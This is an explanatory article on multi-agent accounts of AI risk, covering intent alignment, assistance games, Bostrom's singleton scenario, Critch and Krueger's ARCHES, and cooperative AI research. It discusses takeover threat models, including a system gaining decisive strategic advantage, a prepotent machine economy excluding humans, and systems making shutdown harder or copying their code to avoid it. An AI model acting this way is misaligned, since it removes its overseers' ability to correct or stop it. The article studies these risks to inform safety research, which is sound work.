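# Multi-agent and multipolar accounts of AI risk, and what one-to-one alignment leaves out

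## One person, one AI system: the standard model of alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of it studies one-to-one alignment, which means getting a single agent (an AI system that chooses actions on someone's behalf) to do what a single principal (the person or institution that gave it the task) wants. Multi-agent accounts of AI risk consider many principals delegating to many agents, which affect one another. From about 2020, a minority of researchers argued that such a world could go badly wrong even after someone had solved one-to-one alignment. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) made this argument early and at length. How much of the criticism applies depends on what one-to-one alignment already includes, and its best-known definitions are narrower than the word "alignment" suggests.

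In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, called an AI system aligned with its operator when the system is trying to do what the operator wants it to do (Christiano, 2018). Most later writers quote or dispute this definition. It depends on what the system is trying to do, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. An assistant who buys apples for her employer because she wrongly believes he prefers them to oranges is aligned, since she is trying to get him what he wants. An assistant who misses a harmful side effect is aligned too, and so is one who tries to build an aligned AI but builds an unaligned one by mistake. More knowledge would make any of them a better assistant without making them more aligned.

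Researchers now usually call this property intent alignment. Christiano defined it narrowly to separate the problem of motives from other problems, such as working out which goals are right, that he thought were less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also admitted that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, since the objective that training optimises need not be the system's own aim, just as evolution optimised humans for reproduction without making reproduction their goal. He thought the phrase "what the operator wants" was even more troublesome.

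It becomes more troublesome still when there are several operators. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano first described intent alignment as your AI trying to do what you want. A few sentences later he was talking about what "we" want, and his example of a misaligned system was one that pursues paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. The shift is harmless in conversation, but it treats humanity as one principal with one set of wishes, which is a large assumption.

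### An assistance game with numbers

Two years before Christiano's post, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley, 2016) formalized a related idea as a game between a human and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals from their behavior. If a robot watches someone fetch coffee every morning and adopts the preference it infers, it ends up trying to get coffee for itself. In the paper's game, the robot's objective is instead to maximize the human's reward, and it has to find out what that reward is. Later writers often call this an assistance game.

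The formal model has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state once both have acted. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and actions, and both players receive that number. The reward also depends on a parameter, θ, which represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The model also includes a starting distribution and a discount rate for later rewards.

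In the group's example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. At the start, the robot regards every value of θ as equally likely.

If θ is 0.49, the human likes staples very slightly better. If she chooses whatever is worth most on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to choose this way concludes that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. At the true θ these are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50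 whatever θ is, for a total of 51.

So she does better by teaching the robot than by showing it her best move when θ is close enough to 0.5. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed route is worth 51. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry the upper limit is 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved the game and found that the human should make one of each between those limits. If she considered only her own turn, she would do so only at θ = 0.5.

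The robot that made 90 staples shared the human's reward from the first move and lacked only information. Economists study principal–agent problems, in which an employer must find incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remarked that an artificial agent need not have desires of its own, so misalignment comes entirely from what the principal knows and the agent does not. By Christiano's definition their robot is aligned throughout, like the assistant with the apples. The two standard statements of the problem therefore concern different gaps. Christiano's is about whether the agent has the right motive, while the assistance game assumes that motive and is used to study how the agent learns to act on it.

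Because the two players share a payoff, most of the game theory is unnecessary. The Berkeley group proved that any game of this kind reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who is uncertain about θ. The proof assumes that the human and robot can agree on a joint plan beforehand, which the group called clearly infeasible in reality. They left how two independent players arrive at matching plans to future research. Some difficulty of coordination therefore remains even with one human, one robot and no conflict between them.

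The model contains a principal, an agent, and a gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does. It has no variable for a second agent. Another company's AI system could enter only through the rule for how the world changes from one state to the next, as part of the environment, with no payoff of its own. The model also has no second θ for a second principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a robot that serves several humans with competing objectives as an interesting extension but did not pursue it. Harm to a bystander lowers the reward only if the human cares about the bystander.

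This suggests that one-to-one alignment can describe a failure if the failure can be stated as a difference between what the agent does and what its principal wants. The cases that inspired the framing are easy to describe this way. One textbook example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, and so dumps the dirt out and collects it again. The owner wanted a clean floor and the robot did something else, which fully describes the failure without mentioning any other person or system.

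### When both agents do their job

Other failures do not fit that description. In a version of a standard example from game theory, two fishing companies share one stock of fish, and each has an AI agent in charge of its fleet. Each agent can hold back or fish hard. The table gives the companies' profits, with company A's first.

| | B's agent holds back | B's agent fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
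| **A's agent fishes hard** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent holds back, A's agent earns its company 4 by fishing hard and 3 by holding back. If B's agent fishes hard, A's agent earns 1 by fishing hard and 0 by holding back. Fishing hard is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both agents fish hard and each company makes 1.

That result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the usual formal definition, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of all the others. Some games have several equilibria, and in some the players have to randomise, but this game has exactly one. Both companies would fare better if both agents held back, since each company would then make 3. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change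 that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, but neither agent can bring it about alone. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas, after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both fare worse than if they had kept quiet.

It is hard to find an alignment failure in the table. Company A wants profit, and its agent knows this and tries to secure it. Given what B's agent does, no other choice would have earned A more. The same is true for B. Both agents are intent-aligned, and neither has anything left to learn about its principal's θ. The companies still lose two-thirds of the profit they could have had, and this loss does not appear as a gap between either company and its agent.

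A's agent could not have produced 3 by itself. It got its owners 1, and holding back would have got them 0. The owners might object that they wanted 3, so the agent did not do what they wanted. But for the test to be of any use, "what the principal wants" has to mean what the principal would want the agent to do out of the options it really has. Under that reading, A's agent is not to blame, because the table contains no better action.

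Well-aligned agents won't necessarily overfish. If the two could sign a binding quota, they would be playing a different game with more options, and a capable agent might well find the deal. A framing that cannot express a failure won't help anyone notice or measure it, but that doesn't mean aligned agents will run into it. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, between an agent and its principal, from problems of cooperation, among the agents. In their view, research on one principal and one agent in isolation rests on an assumption that becomes less realistic as people deploy more AI systems.

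### One dominant system or several

Alignment research settled on the two-party model, despite its obvious limits, largely because of what the field's founders expected the future to look like. In *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the subject to a wide readership, Bostrom (2014) distinguished two kinds of outcome. In a unipolar outcome, one superintelligent system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. It uses that advantage to establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligent agencies compete.

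Bostrom thought that which outcome comes about depends mainly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If this transition takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before any other starts. If it takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. He compared these durations with the gaps between when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic technologies, which ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to about sixty for missiles with multiple warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast transition but shorter than a slow one.

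Even a moderate pace of AI progress could produce a single winner. Bostrom imagined a project taking a year to reach strong superintelligence, with the system doing most of the work of improving itself after nine months. A project with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival even reached the nine-month mark.

Under that expectation, the two-party model is a sensible choice. A singleton's values almost entirely determine what happens after it forms, so the task is to get one system's values right. The fishing problem also disappears, since a single authority sets both quotas. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had made this the defining virtue of the idea, since any singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. It could be a democratic world republic as well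 as a machine, and he warned that if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too.

The field's vocabulary reflects this model, since both "control problem" and "alignment" describe a relationship between two parties. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* split the difficulty of controlling a powerful AI into two principal–agent problems. The first is between a project's sponsor and its human developers, where Bostrom thought ordinary management techniques apply. The second, which he called the control problem, is between the project and the system it builds, and needs new techniques. Christiano at first used Bostrom's term and later moved to "alignment" for the particular approach of avoiding any divergence of preferences in the first place.

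Critch and Krueger suggested that early technical work also likely focused on one person because it is natural to begin with the simpler case, and making an AI system do what even one person wants is still difficult in many domains. They noted that the 2014 research agenda of Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which they credit with introducing the concept of alignment for AI systems, did not directly address systems that serve several stakeholders.

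One-to-one alignment does not require a single winner, though, and Christiano, who gave its best-known definition, did not assume one. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he calculated that a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's militaries, and that a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

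Bostrom himself devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes, arguing that analysing them requires game theory, economics and evolutionary theory because interactions between agents constrain the possible outcomes. He doubted that a balance of power could be relied on to keep AI systems in check. Unless the transition were slow, stopping any one project from pulling ahead might take careful orchestration. And a principal whose AI merely got along with its neighbours while pursuing some arbitrary goal would have wasted most of her influence over the future.

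Some people still expect a single winner. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a plan to slow the race between developers where possible, to improve the odds of aligning a singleton at the critical moment. The essay treats this as largely the stated strategy of the leading Western labs and considers it very risky. It also describes an alternative, a fairly stable balance in which many AI systems continue to compete and cooperate long after they surpass human abilities.

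## ARCHES: many people delegating to many AI systems

Andrew Critch and David Krueger published ARCHES in mid-2020. Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. They asked how AI technology could lead to human extinction and what kinds of technical research might help prevent it. They did not try to show that extinction was likely.

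ARCHES is organised around delegation instead of alignment because delegation extends more easily to groups. It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with a committee. Calling a set of systems "aligned" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that each system serves its own principal or that their combined effect is what people want.

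### Four settings

Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of principals (they say "stakeholders") and the number of AI systems, always giving the number of principals first. An institution counts as one principal if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as a single person. Programs count as separate systems if much more information flows inside each one than between them.

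In every setting, people need to be able to comprehend, instruct and control AI systems. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means telling it what to do. Control means keeping or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail, for example by shutting the system down.

One-to-one alignment studies **single/single** delegation, which Critch and Krueger compare to the relationship between a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do, has to explain her wishes in a way he understands, and can cancel his building pass if he starts behaving erratically.

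In **single/multi** delegation, one principal uses several systems, as when a company runs a fleet of delivery robots. Robots that are each told to serve the company can still get in one another's way. Control also becomes harder, because a shutdown procedure that is safe for one robot may be unsafe for the whole fleet, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor takes a sick day but not if all of them do.

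**Multi/single** delegation has several principals and one system. Suppose a committee oversees a powerful AI system, and one member suspects that the system is misaligned. She may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could learn of the proposal, since the others might vote it down and the system might then make any later shutdown harder.

**Multi/multi** delegation involves several people and several AI systems. When two self-driving cars meet, each carrying one passenger, there are four parties. Each car has to serve its own passenger well enough to keep a customer, but it also has to accommodate the other car. Many such cars could cause a traffic jam that none of their passengers wanted.

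### Prepotence and human fragility

Critch and Krueger wanted a threshold for danger that did not depend on superintelligence, which they called prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

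A technology could meet these conditions without being cleverer than people at everything. A virus can destroy a far more complex organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that replicated fast enough might similarly overwhelm civilisation. Critch and Krueger also considered systems that could outdo the world's scientists and engineers combined, and others that could manipulate nations into giving up their resources. CHAI, in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and more likely to come first.

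ARCHES applies the term "AI system" to any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate and whoever built them. So an economy full of machines could be prepotent even if no single machine in it was.

The human fragility argument connects prepotence to extinction. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most possible future states of the Earth would therefore kill us. If an unstoppable technology transforms the planet and nobody has tried to make it safe, it will probably produce one of those states.

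The word "probably" depends on treating the outcome as something like a random draw, as when a planet chosen at random turns out to be uninhabitable, but engineers who want to survive don't choose at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they leave open how much would be enough. The argument is therefore most persuasive where nobody is in a position to make that effort.

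### Would one system become many?

Suppose someone has solved the single/single problem, so that one principal can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system. According to Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis, there will probably soon be incentives for other people to seek a share of control, or for the system's creators or other institutions to replicate it. ARCHES describes four ways this could happen.

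The first is that outsiders will want to own or control part of something so powerful. That is hard to dispute, but they may not succeed. A government can pressure a company within its borders, but it has much less influence over a foreign military laboratory or a project it doesn't know about.

The creators might also disagree about how to use the system. They may never have settled the question, especially if they doubted that the system would work, and the higher stakes could split a group that used to act as one. This is plausible, although a split need not lead to shared control. For example, a group of OpenAI staff left and founded a separate developer, Anthropic, in 2021. A project with a charter that settles such disputes may also go on acting as a single principal.

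Creators can also make money by selling copies. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, added that sellers get information from users, that hoarding a powerful technology can look antisocial, and that political elites will be happier if technical elites share it. The commercial incentive is real, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell access to their models. But it may be weakest for the most powerful systems. A developer whose system could give it lasting dominance would give up its lead by selling copies, and an army might not want to sell at all. Critch expected broad distribution but acknowledged he could be wrong.

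Finally, rival research groups will try to replicate what they see. Whether they succeed in time depends on how fast AI progresses, and Critch and Krueger don't say how long they mean by "soon". As Bostrom argued, a fast enough transition to superintelligence would leave rivals no time to catch up. So the prediction that there will be many systems, rather than one system that many people want a say in, assumes that the transition won't be very fast.

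If the thesis is right, progress on one-to-one alignment could do harm as well as good. A breakthrough could allow several companies to release AI systems, each serving a different customer. This would immediately create a multi/multi setting, even though the engineers who designed each system had not properly accounted for the others. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Understanding the single/single case helps researchers with the harder cases, but products based on that understanding can bring about the harder cases before anyone is ready. Societies often learn from premature deployments, but they could not learn from one that caused extinction.

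### Can existing institutions cope?

On an optimistic view, people could handle all this with existing laws, treaties and organisations, without new technical research. Critch and Krueger's main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals (CFCs). Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after the date they give for the scientific discovery of the damage. Critch and Krueger also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy that maintains the internet's basic protocols by rough consensus.

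Neither example is fully reassuring. Fourteen years is quick for a treaty but could be very slow for AI. Agreeing on internet standards is also easier than the problem the two fishing companies faced. A firm that ignores a shared protocol cuts itself off from the network, whereas a fishing company gains by not cooperating.

For the pessimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. They also cite the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun and mustard gas. Finally, they imagine that ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

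These examples show that technology can outpace the people in charge of it. They are weaker evidence that earlier technical research would have helped. Share prices largely recovered the same day, and the generals' failure had little to do with interactions between automated systems.

Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two views, but they offer a value judgement that they call multi/multi preparedness. They think it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation, and possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. Their judgement requires only that the pessimists might be right and that a catastrophe would be much worse than the effort of preparing for it. It does not settle how much effort should move away from one-to-one alignment, which researchers still dispute.

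### Disasters that take more than one team

ARCHES first classifies risks by whether a single team was primarily responsible for developing a technology that humans could not survive. If no single team was, the case is type 1a, uncoordinated development. If one was, the team may have failed to recognise that the technology was prepotent (1b) or misaligned (1c), lost control of its release (1d), or deployed it voluntarily (1e). "Misaligned" here means only that humanity could not survive the technology. Critch and Krueger chose this minimal definition because people with very different values can agree on it.

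A second tier of risks consists of social conditions that make these events more likely: development races, economic displacement, human enfeeblement (people losing their skills as machines take over their work) and the breakdown of honest discussion about the danger.

For type 1a, Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A deploys an AI system to manage an online platform for developing machine-learning systems. It is powerful but not prepotent, because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the dangerous technology alone, and they did not coordinate to ensure that the combination was safe.

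This example is less damaging to the one-to-one view than it first appears. Group A presumably did not want its system to become unstoppable, so it could still complain that the system acted against its wishes. An aligned system might have asked before adopting the new algorithm. The case is harder to describe in one-to-one terms if, as Critch and Krueger also suggest, some members of both groups see the danger but have local incentives to carry on anyway. They compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon despite the combined effect.

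ARCHES gives a clearer example in its discussion of war. If two hostile teams each build AI systems to fight the other, and the fighting makes the Earth uninhabitable, the warring systems together count as a misaligned prepotent AI, even though each may have fought exactly as its own principal ordered.

Development races also involve at least two teams. Each team may understand the safety problems well but divert resources from them to avoid losing. The resulting disaster could still be a one-to-one failure, in which the winner's system does something the winner never wanted. In that case, alignment techniques that work better and take fewer resources would help. But Critch and Krueger warn that such techniques could also make developers more willing to deploy, and intensify the race. One remedy they propose is to make it easier for several parties to control a single system, so that nobody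 has to win a race to have a say. Companies that tried this would have to avoid breaking antitrust law.

The economic displacement scenario begins with autonomous corporations, perhaps set up by idealists who want more efficient or transparent industries. They outcompete human institutions in finance and manufacturing, then move into mining, oil and forestry. Eventually they can sustain and expand an economy without people, who have no leverage because they have nothing left to trade. The machine economy as a whole is prepotent, and its waste or its use of resources could kill everyone as a side effect. Critch later told a similar but longer story called the Production Web.

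Whether the corporations still have human owners matters a great deal here. If they do, and each AI system really serves its owner, the owners have an obvious reason to object before the air becomes unbreathable, although one owner acting alone might achieve little. If the corporations have no owners, one-to-one alignment does not apply, because there is no principal for the AI systems to serve.

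### The 29 research directions

ARCHES mostly lists research directions and discusses how each might backfire. The table gives the number of directions by setting and by the human ability they would improve.

| Setting | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

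The list is longest for the setting that already had the most research and shortest for multi/multi delegation. This partly reflects Critch and Krueger's view that research on the simpler settings informs research on the more complex ones. But they also struggled to find work to propose. For single/multi control they could identify only problems, such as what it means to shut down a system that can first send its source code to another system.

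One multi/multi research direction, **capacity oversight criteria**, is to work out what resources a group would need to build a prepotent system. Regulators could use the answer to decide which groups must register and accept audits, much as some US farming rules apply only above a certain level of production or fuel storage. Computing would fall into four classes: obviously safe, requiring the developer's own precautions, requiring outside oversight, and forbidden.

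Because nobody can find these limits by building prepotent systems, Critch and Krueger suggest starting by measuring how processing speed, memory and parallel computing affect an algorithm's ability to beat humans or other algorithms at games. The eventual aim is a theory that predicts, without running the contest, when one system will dominate another. Such a theory could support a treaty under which no population may build technology that is prepotent relative to another. Critch and Krueger also warn that developers might operate just below a published threshold, as drivers do with speed limits, and that malicious groups would learn from it what to acquire.

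Another direction, **human-compatible equilibria**, is the search for economic and social roles in which there is little incentive to replace a person with a machine. In Critch and Krueger's example, Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract customers. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings, so she hires one too, first for the layout, then for the headlines and finally for whole posts. The firm does what she asks at every step but ends up replacing her as a writer.

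To study delegation formally, ARCHES uses the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium. Two players each submit a computer program to play a game on their behalf. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would gain by replacing her own. This differs from a Nash equilibrium in that the players consider replacing the whole agent rather than changing a strategy.

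Now let H be a human, Q an AI system and P a program that models the human. Critch and Krueger informally define a human-compatible equilibrium as a triple (H, P, Q) that meets two conditions:

- P and Q are in a program equilibrium.
- P playing against Q is an excellent predictor of how H would play against Q.

The definition is only as good as the model P, and people can change their behaviour in ways that a model misses.

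Humans may fail to find such an equilibrium because they are slower than software or make worse decisions. They also cannot show anyone their source code. Critch had earlier proved that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, by finding proofs about what the other will do. This kind of cooperation could save the fishing companies, but it could also produce a machine economy in which programs cooperate with one another and exclude people, whose trustworthiness is hard to prove. Critch and Krueger hope that good models of human decision-making would allow people to take part. They warn that the same research could help machines form stable arrangements that work badly for humans.

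The remaining multi/multi directions are social contract learning, which would teach AI systems to respect the norms of the many parties they affect, and reimplementation security, which would prevent one party from modifying its system in ways that endanger the rest.

### Which research did Critch think would help?

ARCHES did not rank its research directions, but in November 2020 Critch scored ten existing research areas on the AI Alignment Forum. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made essentially no allowance for other researchers' opinions. In the table, "zero" means that the simplest case an area applies to involves no humans, and a higher neglect score means that an area received too little attention.

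| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
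| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems to interact, only 2 for helpfulness. He thought most existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries would come from the complexity of multi-agent behaviour, but he expected companies to use the research mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He saw more promise in getting independently trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this might prevent destructive conflicts. Even so, machines that became better and faster than humans at cooperating might gradually exclude humans. He gave multi-agent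 reinforcement learning 6 for educational value because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

The areas Critch rated highest would help people govern AI. He argued that politicians can more easily demand something of technology companies if researchers have already shown that it is feasible. If the necessary algorithms are ten years away, a company can plausibly say a rule is impossible to follow. Accountability research scored 8 partly because companies could develop dangerous algorithms in private with almost no public rules, while pharmaceutical companies working with viruses needed certification and faced outside audits. Its educational score was low because so little technical work existed.

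Computational social choice studies algorithms for making group decisions, such as voting systems. Critch expected widely available, individually aligned AI systems to make society too fast and complicated for humans to monitor, so other algorithms would have to hold those systems to account. He thought leaving the design of those algorithms to future AI systems was a terrible idea, because people would then be less able to check the answers. Interpretability belongs to the single/single setting, but he valued it largely because rival institutions and countries might cooperate more readily if they could understand one another's AI systems.

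Critch's comments on side effects come closest to addressing the limits of one-to-one alignment. An AI system can accidentally harm its own principal, or it can harm outsiders, either through its own actions or by interacting with another system. Critch considered harm from such interactions the hardest to prevent. Legal systems can more easily punish harm when one party is responsible. The Future of Life Institute (2020) titled one section of its podcast interview with Critch about ARCHES "Existential risk is most likely to obtain through externalities".

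Critch also gave a numerical example of the problem of scale. Suppose AI systems carry out a million operations, such as making an important decision or upgrading another system, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. To be just 55% confident that all of them will be safe, one needs an average confidence of about 99.99994% in each, given that the earlier ones were safe. A long safe record can justify greater confidence in the next operation, but less so if the world is changing.

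Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, scored only 1. Critch thought that companies would use it mostly to sell products and advertisements, and that progress in alignment would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He made a similar argument about robustness. His argument assumes that companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better techniques only bring the release date forward. Christiano questioned this assumption in the comments. If companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, better techniques can also make the released system more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that he could treat it as roughly the only factor.

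## How cooperative AI research was founded and what it set out to study

Other researchers in 2020 shared Critch and Krueger's view that alignment work had neglected the interactions between AI systems. A few months before ARCHES appeared, Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. That December, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of them at DeepMind, gave the new field its name in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Clifton was worried about catastrophic conflict between powerful systems, while Dafoe and colleagues were more concerned with joint gains that agents fail to realise.

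### Clifton on catastrophic conflict

Clifton wrote about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among the actors that have it, including destructive wars, coercion, and long-lasting versions of the fishing companies' problem. In each case, those involved waste something they could have kept. Even an extortionist who carries out a threat usually ends up worse off, because doing harm uses resources and risks retaliation. People with powerful but narrow AI tools could fail in the same ways as autonomous agents.

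Many of these failures are social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but individual players may have reason not to. In Clifton's formal version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), better than cooperating alone (R > S), and better than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S).

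Players must also be tempted to defect, which means that at least one of greed and fear must be positive. Greed (T − R) is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear (P − S) is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. The table applies the definition to Clifton's three examples and to the fishing companies.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
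| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fishing companies | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Their only motive to defect is greed, since a crash is much worse than giving way. (With Clifton's numbers, the third condition holds only as a tie.) In the Stag Hunt, two hunters need each other to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Here the only motive to defect is fear that the other hunter will, so a hunter who trusts her partner has no reason to.

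Clifton expected AI to change how such games play out, because AI systems may be better than people at making credible commitments, modifying themselves or creating successors, and modelling one another. These abilities could help or harm. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. If the drivers can watch each other closely, each may notice in time that the other is about to commit. But being watched can also give a driver a reason to commit, because throwing away the wheel gains her nothing unless the other driver can see it.

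Clifton asked which kinds of credibility lead to good outcomes. Courts make promises credible by enforcing contracts, which has made a great deal of trade possible. But the law typically doesn't let people make their threats credible by arranging to be jailed if they fail to carry them out.

Clifton also asked whether a world with one dominant actor would be safer. Given the international relations literature on different distributions of power, he doubted that the answer was simply yes, even though such an actor would seem to have nobody left to fight once it had won. The rest of his agenda covers peaceful bargaining strategies, experiments with existing machine-learning systems, the behaviour of people who oversee AI, and unsolved problems in decision theory.

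The Center on Long-Term Risk had a particular reason to care about conflict because it tries to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In an account of its multi-agent work, it ranked cases in which agents deliberately cause great suffering among the largest of these risks. Threats are an obvious way for such cases to arise, since an agent that makes a threat will choose something its target badly wants to avoid.

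### Dafoe and colleagues on missed gains

Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperation problem broadly, as any situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Their examples range from scheduling a meeting to preparing for a pandemic. The agents can be people, machines or organisations, and AI can contribute as a participant, as a tool such as translation software, or as a way of studying social systems.

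They argued that machine learning had concentrated on an unrepresentative kind of game. In chess, Go and two-player poker, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Researchers like these games partly because they can efficiently compute an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does.

But pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two players a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords, a crude measure, to estimate how often researchers cited work on each kind of game. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research went to work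 on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

By this standard, two hunters who each settle for a hare have failed, even though neither is worse off than before. Clifton was mainly trying to prevent the equivalent of the crash in Chicken. The two motives could lead to different designs. Someone who wants more joint gains has reason to give AI agents a strong ability to commit to actions, while someone who fears the worst conflicts might give up some of those gains to stop agents from making irrevocable threats.

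In practice, the two programmes overlap considerably. The Center on Long-Term Risk thought that more cooperative AI systems would be valuable to anyone who wants to shape the long-run future, and cited cooperative AI and ARCHES as examples of work with motives other than its own.

### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues distinguished cooperative AI from alignment. They treated alignment as a "vertical" coordination problem between a principal and an agent, in which the principal's preferences take priority. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems among several principals whose preferences all count. As people delegate more to AI systems, more of the horizontal interaction takes place between those systems.

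Alignment researchers try to give an agent the right preferences, while cooperative AI researchers take preferences as given. If alignment succeeds completely, principal and agent have the same interests, which Dafoe and colleagues call an edge case among cooperation problems. In their view, this explains why alignment research has paid relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. The fishing companies have perfect vertical but poor horizontal coordination, so this framework covers a loss that the two-party model left out.

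Cooperative AI has the opposite limitation, since two misaligned agents could cooperate perfectly and achieve something that neither of their principals wanted. Dafoe and colleagues therefore presented alignment and cooperative AI as complements. The two also overlap, because an agent that represents someone in a negotiation has to know what that person wants. For this reason, Dafoe and colleagues included assistance games in their survey of the field.

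### The four capabilities

The survey is organised around four things that agents need in order to cooperate, and for each it gives a simple game in which agents fail without it.

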